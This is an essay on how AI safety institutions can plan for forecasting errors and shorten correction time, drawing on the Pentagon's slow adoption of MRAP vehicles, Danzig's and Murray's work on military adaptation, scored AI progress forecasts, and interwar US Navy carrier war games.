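# Preparing AI Safety Institutions to Correct Course Quickly

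## The choice between predicting and preparing to be wrong

An AI safety institution is a public body, an independent evaluator or a team inside a company whose job is to find and limit dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These institutions have to plan for systems that nobody has built yet and whose progress nobody forecasts well. They can try to forecast better, or they can assume that many forecasts will fail and spend money and staff on noticing errors early and correcting them fast. Most institutions will do some of each and have to decide how much. Armed forces have long faced the same decision, because they prepare in peacetime for wars whose date, place and enemy they do not know, and officials and historians have written extensively about how that preparation goes wrong.

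### Armoured vehicles for Iraq

Richard Danzig, who had been President Clinton's Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Driving in the Dark* (2011) about how the US Department of Defense chooses equipment. He based part of his argument on a vehicle that reached Iraq late. The department had designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, but in Iraq they faced improvised explosive devices, bombs that insurgents hid in and beside the road. These bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of US deaths there from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. Manufacturers already sold a better vehicle, the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), which sits high off the ground and carries heavy armour. Commanders asked for it, but by Danzig's account the Pentagon took more than two years to act, until late 2007.

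Danzig's source for the case was a study by Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, and their dates are finer than his. A military police commander in Iraq asked for a lighter vehicle of similar design in June 2003, three months after the invasion. Other commanders began asking for MRAPs that September. In February 2005 a Marine commander sent a formal urgent request, and the next month senior Marine officers heard the case for buying at once. The assistant commandant ordered a review for the next meeting. It did not happen, and the Marines decided to hold out for a future vehicle that would be both mobile and well protected. (Pentagon experts were meanwhile advising the Iraqi army to get MRAPs.)

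In 2006 the Pentagon approved 1,185 mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs, but gave them little priority. In March 2007 two generals told Congress that MRAPs were an "unfunded requirement", meaning that the services wanted them but had left them out of their budgets. One of the generals testified at the same hearing that the vehicles might cut casualties by as much as two-thirds. Two months later Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, made MRAPs the department's highest-priority purchase, and more than 10,000 reached the troops in about a year and a half.

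Lamb and colleagues blame the requirements process, in which the services decide what they need, rather than the purchasing system, which performed well once it had an order and money. MRAPs suited a kind of war that service leaders disliked and hoped would be short. Officers also argued that insurgents would build bigger bombs. Lamb and colleagues answer that by this logic no army would ever use armour, and that bigger bombs take longer to make and bury, which gives patrols a better chance of catching the bombers.

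Not everyone agrees that the vehicles were worth the rush. *Of IEDs and MRAPs* (2007), from the Washington think tank CSBA, raised the concern that crash production for the threat of the day could leave the force weaker for its other missions and for later wars. The casualty figures do not settle the matter. Bombs' share of US casualties fell from almost 60 percent when MRAPs began arriving in November 2007 to 5 percent in December 2008, but violence of all kinds also fell over that period as US strategy changed. Lamb and colleagues also estimate that with earlier MRAPs the war's US death toll to the end of 2008 would have been 2,612 instead of 4,221, assuming that the vehicles save 65 percent of those whom bombs would otherwise have killed. The estimate therefore requires about 2,475 bomb deaths, nearly three in five of all US deaths since the invasion. That looks generous, because the vehicles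 could not have arrived in numbers before late 2005.

Danzig criticizes how long it took to resolve the objections, leaving aside their merits. He quotes an unnamed participant who defended the delay by asking who could have had a crystal ball in 2003, and he replies that since nobody ever has one, the department needs faster decisions. His reply is fair but incomplete. Insurgents were using every main type of bomb by 2005 at the latest, and the requests were on file, so by then nobody needed to predict the threat. The delay came from people who had the evidence and did not act on it, and better forecasting would have done little to shorten it.

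### Why long-range predictions fail

Danzig sets out ten propositions, five on why prediction fails and five on what to do about it. He starts by arguing that people find uncertainty painful and that a good prediction only makes them want another. A national security adviser who hears that some country will probably build a nuclear weapon will ask when, how many, how reliable and with what intent, until no one can answer. Danzig compares this to driving beyond one's headlights. His main evidence on accuracy comes from Philip Tetlock, who put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts over 15 years and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts.

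He thinks the Pentagon has the habit worse than most. From the 1960s it measured most of its investments against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and the Soviet Union happened to be a slow and unusually predictable opponent. The Pentagon kept the same planning procedures after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Danzig argues that better methods cannot make long-range predictions reliable. He uses a scale of uncertainty from the consultant Hugh Courtney, which runs from one clear future, such as next month's wage bill, to a short list of possible outcomes, then a range with known limits, and finally a future with no limits anyone can state. A weapon that will serve for decades belongs partly in the last category, because its usefulness depends on technology, economies, domestic and foreign politics, and the nature of war, which all change together and affect one another. Small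 accidents can also decide large outcomes. Danzig's example is the confusing ballot paper in Palm Beach County, Florida, in the 2000 presidential election. About 2,000 people voted for Pat Buchanan when they meant to vote for Al Gore, Gore lost the state and so the presidency, and the winner chose to invade Iraq.

A reader can doubt the last link and still accept the point. But while the example shows that nobody could have predicted that particular war, it leaves open whether anyone could have expected a war of that kind. Lamb and colleagues note that Pentagon planners had long insisted in their papers that irregular warfare, meaning war against insurgents and guerrillas, would be a large part of future warfare. US forces had also added armour to their light vehicles for Somalia, let the programme lapse, and rushed it back for Bosnia. When they went into Iraq, 2 percent of the Army's 110,000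 Humvees had armour.

Danzig describes this difference as one between prediction and foresight. A prediction picks out a particular turn of events, while foresight identifies the main variables and a range of possible futures without committing to one. The most harmful kind of prediction is the point prediction, which names one outcome or date that a plan then depends on.

Danzig argues that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen, and he cites the historian Niall Ferguson on the bond markets of 1914. Investors had talked for decades about a great European war, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the war surprised even the financially sophisticated. A century later, some investors who foresaw the collapse of US house prices suffered while they waited for it. A planner who predicts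 the right danger but the wrong date may spend money on tools that are out of date when the danger comes, or may have nothing ready.

The usual remedy is to plan against several scenarios, an approach Danzig supports. In the early 1980s, staff at the oil company Shell showed that a set of contrasting futures could expose hidden assumptions and teach people which signs to watch for. But any handful of scenarios is an arbitrary sample of what might happen. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, tried to address this with software that generates thousands or even millions of scenarios, against which planners can test a policy. Even so, scenarios help planners judge strategies but, in Danzig's words, "do not provide the strategies", so planners still have the hard task of devising a policy that works even if their predictions are wrong.

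### Danzig's five remedies

Danzig wants planners to "simultaneously predict and plan for predictive failure". He complains that planning for predictive failure gets far less investment than prediction does, and his remedies are meant to help with that planning.

He would speed up decisions, because delay increases dependence on prediction. If a vehicle takes 15 years to go from concept to mass production and then serves for 20, its designers have to guess at conditions up to 35 years away. If those periods were three and seven years, they would have to guess only ten years ahead. He also wants a separate rapid procedure, set up in advance, which the Secretary of Defense could invoke for urgent needs that nobody foresaw. He would postpone some other decisions. A programme can start now and choose its software late, when the designers know more about what is available and how people will use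 the product. Deciding faster and deciding later are compatible, since both shorten the time between choosing a thing and using it.

Another option is a factory that can change what it makes, not only how much. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had shown that it could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, without having to guess the virus beforehand.

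Equipment should be adaptable too. Danzig contrasts the F-22 fighter, designed very precisely for a narrow mission, with the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box" that has carried weapons and done jobs its designers never imagined. His best example is a detector for biological attacks. The existing detectors sampled the air for a list of known pathogens, so an attacker could evade them by engineering a new one. Danzig would instead test the blood of police officers and firefighters as they come off shift for early signs of any infection. An attacker can choose from many pathogens but must make people ill. This approach also relies on a prediction about what attackers want, but that prediction is much safer than a list of germs.

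He would also build more things to last a few years instead of decades, so that frequent replacements can use what people have learned since. He would pay for rival approaches too. When the Army finally bought MRAPs, it chose a 40,000-pound model, while the Marines wanted a vehicle closer to a Humvee's 16,000 pounds, light enough for their helicopters to lift. Commanders in Afghanistan later needed mobility more than weight. The disagreement between the services, which looks wasteful in a budget, had left more than one design to work from.

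The case for the remedies is weaker than the case against prediction. It rests mostly on examples, some of them programmes that had not yet delivered anything. The B-52 is an especially questionable example because it was picked out after it had proved versatile. Danzig himself warns against a similar mistake, judging prediction by Winston Churchill's successes while forgetting his failures and everyone else who guessed wrong. He also admits that the Pentagon lacked a good way to value flexibility. That is a serious gap, since flexibility costs money immediately and helps only in futures that may not come.

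### Howard, Murray and correction time

According to Greenwald (2021), the historian Michael Howard warned military leaders in the 1970s that they would inevitably fail to predict how the next war would go. He thought they needed to avoid being "too badly wrong" and be able to adapt in time. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks quotes him on doctrine, an organisation's official account of how it will do its work. Howard believed that doctrine may well be wrong, and that what matters is the "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives".

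Howard's point about not being too badly wrong is easier to forget than his point about speed. A force whose picture of war is far enough off can lose before it has learned anything. So on Howard's view, foresight is still needed to keep the first error small enough to correct in time. Strategic Studies Quarterly reprints Gates's much-repeated joke about American predictions of the next war since Vietnam: "We have never once gotten it right." The joke is less damning than it sounds, because what matters to Howard is how far off each prediction was, and Gates counts only whether it was right.

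In *Military Adaptation in War* (2011), Williamson Murray starts from Howard's claim and distinguishes innovation, which is change a force makes in peacetime, from adaptation, which is change it makes during a war. In peacetime, a force has time to think but cannot reproduce the conditions of battle. In war, it has very little time, but combat results can show what needs changing if people identify the lessons and learn them, which Murray calls a major "if". David Barno and Nora Bensahel instead draw the distinction by resources. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Adaptation Under Fire*, they describe an adapting force as having enough resources but little time, and an innovating force as having plenty of time but too few resources. Murray's version is more useful for judging safety institutions because it is based on where the evidence comes from.

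Murray also denies that a force can neglect peacetime preparation and rely on improvising later. He finds that forces adapt more quickly in war when they evaluate their peacetime exercises more honestly. Those that ignore inconvenient data in peace tend to keep ignoring it in war, and most forces try to impose their pre-war ideas on the actual war until their losses become too great. He has some sympathy with them, because armies depend on discipline and respect for superiors, and it is hard to instill these while also training subordinates to question what their superiors say, as adaptation requires.

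Adaptability is the ability to change plans, rules, tools or staffing quickly once they prove wrong. One way to measure it is correction time, the time from the first sign of an error to changed practice. Correction has four steps: detecting the error, deciding what to do, acting, and spreading the lesson to everyone who needs it. The dates that Lamb and colleagues give for the MRAP divide roughly like this.

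| Step | What happened | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Roadside bombs become the main threat, and the first request for a mine-resistant vehicle follows, by June 2003 | About 3 months from the invasion |
| Deciding | From that request to Gates's decision in May 2007 | 47 months (27 from the formal Marine request) |
| Acting | From Gates's decision to 10,000 vehicles deployed in December 2008 | 19 months |
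| Spreading the lesson | Within months of Gates's decision, officials tell Congress that the vehicles will later go into storage | Unfinished |

Deciding took about 70 percent of the time. The industrial effort, which people compared with the Second World War, took much less. It went fast partly because Army engineers had already bought and tested a handful of MRAPs for clearing mines. Halving the time spent deciding would have saved nearly two years, compared with less than ten months from halving the production time.

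A feedback loop is a standing channel that carries evidence of failure to people who can change the practice that failed. The table also shows why a good one needs more than reports. The Pentagon had a large organisation for countering roadside bombs, with $12.4 billion to spend from 2006 to 2008, but it had no authority to buy better vehicles and preferred to go after the bomb-makers. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, identify three barriers that slow learning in the US military, including the gap between those who fight and those who equip them, and budgets that follow predicted requirements instead of current need. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More* summarises the work of the military writer Meir Finkel, who counts the rapid spread of combat lessons among the main elements of a flexible force, since otherwise only the unit that suffered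 learns anything.

### What AI safety institutions must decide early

AI safety institutions make many of their choices before they have the evidence. A government institute has to hire specialists in biology or computer security, buy computing power and negotiate access to unreleased models before it knows which danger will arrive first. Its staff design evaluations, structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for abilities that models may not have yet. A company publishes a safety framework, a policy that links levels of AI capability to required safeguards. For that framework, it has to choose thresholds in advance, the levels of capability or risk that trigger a required action, much as a Pentagon office writes a requirement. Lawmakers choose definitions that may stand for years. Each of these choices depends on a forecast, and an evaluation that checks for a fixed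 list of dangerous abilities has the same weakness as the detector with its list of germs.

In Murray's terms, these institutions are innovating and adapting at once. People use AI systems every day, so ordinary faults show up quickly. But the institutions have no such results to learn from for the gravest dangers, and they might have no chance to correct some errors.

Danzig has since turned to AI, in a paper subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now* and in an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He is still sceptical of prediction. He compares guessing the effects of AI to trying, in 1500, to guess what markets would do to family life, cities and the state over the next two centuries, except that this time the change may take less than a decade. He expects progress to be "spiky", fast in some abilities and slow in others, and he doubts that human-level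 or superhuman AI will arrive in a single event that overwhelms everything else.

He worries that officials use the great future event as a reason to wait. In the 1990s, some officers resisted vaccinating troops against anthrax because they hoped for a vaccine against every biological threat, and a Nobel laureate had to tell them this was a fantasy. He wants the Defense Department to build AI expertise at senior levels, a working knowledge of AI among everyone else, and closer ties with AI companies, and to plan in months or years rather than days or decades. The urgency is greatest in computer security, where AI helps both attackers and defenders and whoever moves first gains a short-lived advantage.

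This is consistent with Danzig's earlier advice to delay some decisions, because he wanted to delay specific design choices, while the general capacities he wants at once would be useful in many futures. His interviewer Teddy Collins, who had helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, raised the opposite concern, that officials may expect too little change. Collins had met officials who said they fully understood how important AI was, but then said it might speed up some existing process by 30 percent in 18 months. Danzig agreed that this was part of the same failure and said that the first need in either case was expertise. That seems right for hiring and for relations with companies. It is less clear for thresholds and rules, because a rule written for a 30 percent gain may be useless if the change is as large as Collins feared.

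Danzig also said that competition removes private firms that fail to change, but "We're not generating alternative Navies." An established service has to reform itself, and he thinks it rarely does so without determined civilian leaders working with open-minded officers. In his view, Congress can slow or speed up change but cannot direct it. The MRAP program fits this account, since the vehicles came in large numbers only after Congress had pushed for years and a Secretary of Defense stepped in. A government with one AI safety institute likewise has no rival institute to expose its mistakes, so someone outside it needs both the standing to notice that it is wrong and the power to make it change.

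## How well AI progress has been forecast

By late 2026, many forecasts about AI had come due and been scored. Forecasters predicted AI test scores a year ahead fairly well but did worse on most other things, and when they were wrong, they had usually underestimated progress. Advice on governing AI nevertheless often starts from the view that nobody can forecast it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, assumes that public bodies cannot rely on any single forecast and wants rules that would still work if progress slowed, continued or sped up. He cites OECD scenario work that found too little evidence to rule out any of those futures.

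### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, AI company leaders, the general public and Todd himself. Many were collected through LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly and that Todd joined in August 2025. Several concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models.

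| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
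| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18. One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers would have considered extreme. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

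The scorecard probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Todd wrote in October, but most of the forecasts come due in December. Because a record benchmark score can only go up, he could already tell if a forecast was too low, but hardly ever if it was too high. (His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.) Still, the timing cannot explain an error as large as the gap between 32 and 94 percent.

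The revenue figures also depend on how companies count sales through partners. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the $70 billion that news outlets had widely reported in September, because the higher figure counted partner sales in full. The July total may be too high for the same reason. But Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion in September, so the two companies together had passed $90 billion by then even if OpenAI's was $50 billion. That sum mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts partner sales in full.

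### Judgement and trend lines

In an older tournament, described by Rose Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks, with incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons. On the short-range questions, whose outcomes are now known, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public but did not beat simple algorithms. The long-range AI forecasts cannot be scored yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* reports that the superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

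If simple algorithms do as well as experts, a forecaster might do better by just extending the trend line. A question about ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast events, allows a fairly direct comparison. The institute asked its panel when AI would beat top human forecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. People who simply extended the line on the graph expected it in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). The question remains open until AI beats top human forecasters, but the trend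 line looks better than any of the three medians.

Todd's explanation of his errors also favours trend lines. In early 2025 he saw a slow trend from before 2024 and a faster one since. He was unsure which would last, so he often picked a number between them, but the faster trend held. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a model can do well sooner than a low score suggests.

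But extrapolating a trend is only useful while the growth rate holds. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (2026) reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. A forecast that assumed the previous year's growth rate would have been too low in both 2025 and early 2026.

Something similar may now be happening to capabilities. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The previous record was 169, and at 14 points a year a five-point gain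 should take about four months.

One high score is weak evidence that progress has sped up, and the scale is less precise than it looks. Epoch has listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and at 166 at different times, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress. A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies between fields. Lee showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where it was behind Fable 5.1 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). An institution worried about hacking needs the score for the relevant field.

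Stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

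METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up has a wide margin of error, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR calculated that progress had accelerated 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up but had no decisive evidence for this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is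 true, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research work. (She works at METR but took no part in the review.) A model's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms multiplied by the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first. If better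 models then speed up researchers further, progress will exceed even the new trend. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it depends on a very simple model of research.

The speed-up surprised well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The change is clear only in the models that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Access to the company's data, which its own staff already had, would have helped forecasters more than better methods.

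### Scores, dates and effects

A safety institution might want to forecast benchmark scores, the dates when dangerous capabilities arrive, or AI's effects in the world. Forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead have a good record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts after the year had ended, which avoids the problem with Todd's October deadline. The 421 forecasters came mostly through the AI Digest website's newsletter and social media posts. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were also almost exactly right on a set of machine-learning research problems. They overestimated the score on a software engineering benchmark (88 percent forecast, 80.9 actual) and underestimated scores on simple computer tasks (60 against 72.6) and hacking competitions (62 against 82). Epoch AI thinks the hacking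 forecast was low partly because some people reasoned from the difficulty of the problems instead of extending the existing trend.

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those with longer timelines did about as well as the rest, so enthusiasm about AI alone does not explain the result. Todd's forecast shows how much the choice of forecaster can matter. In August 2025 he forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, lower than this group's forecast for the end of 2025.

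The forecasting record on dangerous capabilities is short and poor. The same people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its models' assigned risk levels during 2025. Their median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. Forecasts like these are often measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The three medians score about 0.26, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to prove anything, and events with a 30 percent chance do happen. Epoch AI still considers the weapons forecast a mistake, because respondents doubted that models could give much help to non-experts.

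Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April. Even after the fact, people can disagree about whether a capability has arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" another of its thresholds, for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that one. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

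The maths forecast, which gave a date of 2054, is the clearest case of a large group of experts trying to predict when AI would gain a capability. It was 28 years too late. Although the forecast was not about a danger, the error fits Danzig's point about timing.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been both too low and too high. The Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to call computers and technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on national income or employment. Greater capability also does not automatically lead to harm. Epoch AI found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the arrival of Claude Fable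 5, and Stewart (2026) reported this in *The Epoch Brief* alongside the finding that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. Epoch AI suspects that people forecast effects badly partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from, and institutions could fund the collection of better data.

### Forecasts that run late

If forecasts mostly err in one direction, an institution can correct for it. For example, if forecast dates are usually a year too late, it can subtract a year. This would have helped on most of Todd's questions, and his rule for company leaders is the same kind of correction.

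It is hard to know how much to shorten forecast timelines, because past errors have varied so widely. Most forecasters predicted progress on task length about eight months too late, Todd was more than three years too late on FrontierMath, and the AI researchers were decades too late on maths. Many of these errors may also share one cause, the unexpected speed-up since 2024, so the number of underestimates is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it seems.

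Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected more from AI than they had nine months before. Anyone who adjusts forecasters' new forecasts by the size of their old errors will therefore correct for the same errors twice.

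Short-range forecasts are more useful. If an evaluator knows roughly what models will score next year, it has most of a year to hire people and write harder tests. Such forecasts are also becoming cheap. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 tournament, a difference that was not statistically significant. An institution could therefore use AI to repeat its important forecasts every week and watch for changes.

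But these contests mostly use questions with clear answers, and Alexander says researchers still need to find out how well AI forecasters do on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question of how likely one event is if another happens first. Safety institutions need answers to many of these, such as how likely an attack becomes if a company releases a certain model.

### An evaluator whose tests become too easy

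Suppose that in January 2026 an evaluator has a set of software tasks, the longest of which take a skilled person 32 hours. The best model can complete two-hour tasks about half the time. The tests become too easy once that length has doubled four times, to 32 hours, because the evaluator can then report only that a model is above the top of the scale.

To see how fast this length has been growing, the evaluator uses METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which puts the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025 at a doubling about every seven months. Four doublings would take 28 months, so the evaluator expects its tests to last until May 2028. New tests take nine months to build, so it plans to start building them in August 2027. But suppose the true doubling time is four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models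 would then reach 32-hour tasks after 16 months, in May 2027, a year earlier than forecast. If the evaluator kept to its plan, it would have no usable test for 12 months, while models went from 32-hour tasks to 256-hour ones, more than six weeks of full-time work.

The evaluator could instead have moved the forecast a year earlier, or measured the best model every three months and started building a test at a fixed trigger, such as the first sign that models had reached four-hour tasks. The table gives the months without a usable test under each plan. The last column assumes that progress speeds up again, to a doubling every two months, which nobody in the example foresaw.

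| Plan | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the original forecast | 12 | 20 |
| Start building once the tests are too easy | 9 to 12 | 9 to 12 |
| Move the forecast a year earlier | 0 | 8 |
| Start when models reach four-hour tasks | 0 | 3 to 6 |
| The same, with new tests built in three months instead of nine | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the forecast works perfectly if the error is the one the evaluator expected. The trigger works equally well in that case and better if progress speeds up, but it also requires some foresight, because someone had to choose four hours rather than 16. Only building faster closes the gap in both cases.

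Real evaluators have less time than this. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release, or not at all, because it lacks capacity, so a trigger could go unnoticed for longer than three months. Tests also become unreliable before they become too easy. In January 2026, even after METR had added longer tasks, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. In March, when METR was again running out of hard enough tasks, a correction to its statistical model cut recent models' results by up to 20 percent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

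AI may master some tests in less time than they take to build. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Building tests faster is hard because people have to try the tasks to show how long they take. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. AI could perhaps do some of the work, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

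## The US Navy learns to use aircraft carriers, 1919–1945

An AI evaluator often has to write tests for models that nobody has built yet. The US Navy had a similar problem with aircraft carriers after the First World War. Officers could see that aircraft would matter at sea, but in 1919 the Navy had no carrier, and it organised its fleet around gun battles between lines of battleships. Its first carrier, the Langley, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, the Navy meant it to be "no more than an experiment". By 1944 carriers were the core of the fleet advancing on Japan. Officers had worked out some of the basic rules for using them by playing war games with miniature ships.

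### War games before the ships

A war game is a rule-based simulation in which people make decisions against an opponent or a developing crisis. The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, had used such games since the late 19th century. *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (Trent Hone, 2017) credits Captain Henry Taylor, who became the college's president in 1893, with making them central to the course. Taylor set problems with no official solution because he wanted students to practise deciding quickly.

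Admiral William Sims, who had commanded US naval forces in Europe during the war, returned to run the college and rebuilt the games to test new technology. He already had a method from his time commanding the Atlantic Fleet's torpedo flotilla, which he took over in 1913. He had brought its captains together in frequent conferences, where they worked through imaginary battles and agreed how to act in them. The flotilla then did better than expected in exercises at sea.

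Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, treats serious, honest opposition as central to the Newport games. One group of officers commanded the Blue (American) fleet, another played the enemy and tried to beat it, and they tested ideas until the ideas failed. Sims also wanted the rules to follow real data. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, says the college's teachers exchanged letters regularly with naval aviators and later with the Bureau of Aeronautics, which the Navy set up in 1921 to run its aviation. Rank mattered less than usual. When some of the cleverest students told Captain Harris Laning, director of the tactics department, that they meant to find better methods than his, he backed them. He let them use aircraft almost as they liked, provided the planes did only what aviators said planes could do.

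In a game at the end of 1923, Blue had five carriers and its opponent had four. Blue attacked with 200 aircraft and damaged the opponent's carriers and one battleship. The players learned from games like this that carriers fight differently from battleships. Battleships fire more or less continuously, and their gunners can turn to a new target when one sinks. A carrier's aircraft attack together, then have to return, refuel and rearm before they can attack again. Carriers therefore strike in pulses, and the damage from each pulse rises in proportion to the number of aircraft in it.

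Suppose two opposing carriers have 40 aircraft each, ten aircraft score one hit on average, and two hits close a flight deck. One carrier can launch all 40 aircraft together, but the other can launch only ten at a time. If their first strikes cross in the air, the better-organised carrier takes one hit and keeps fighting, while its opponent takes four hits, which close its deck and prevent it from launching its other 30 aircraft.

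The Navy therefore concluded, before it had a carrier ready for operations, that a fleet should strike first and should strike the enemy's carriers before anything else. It also concluded that a carrier should take as many aircraft to sea as possible, and that its crew should launch, land and handle them as fast as possible.

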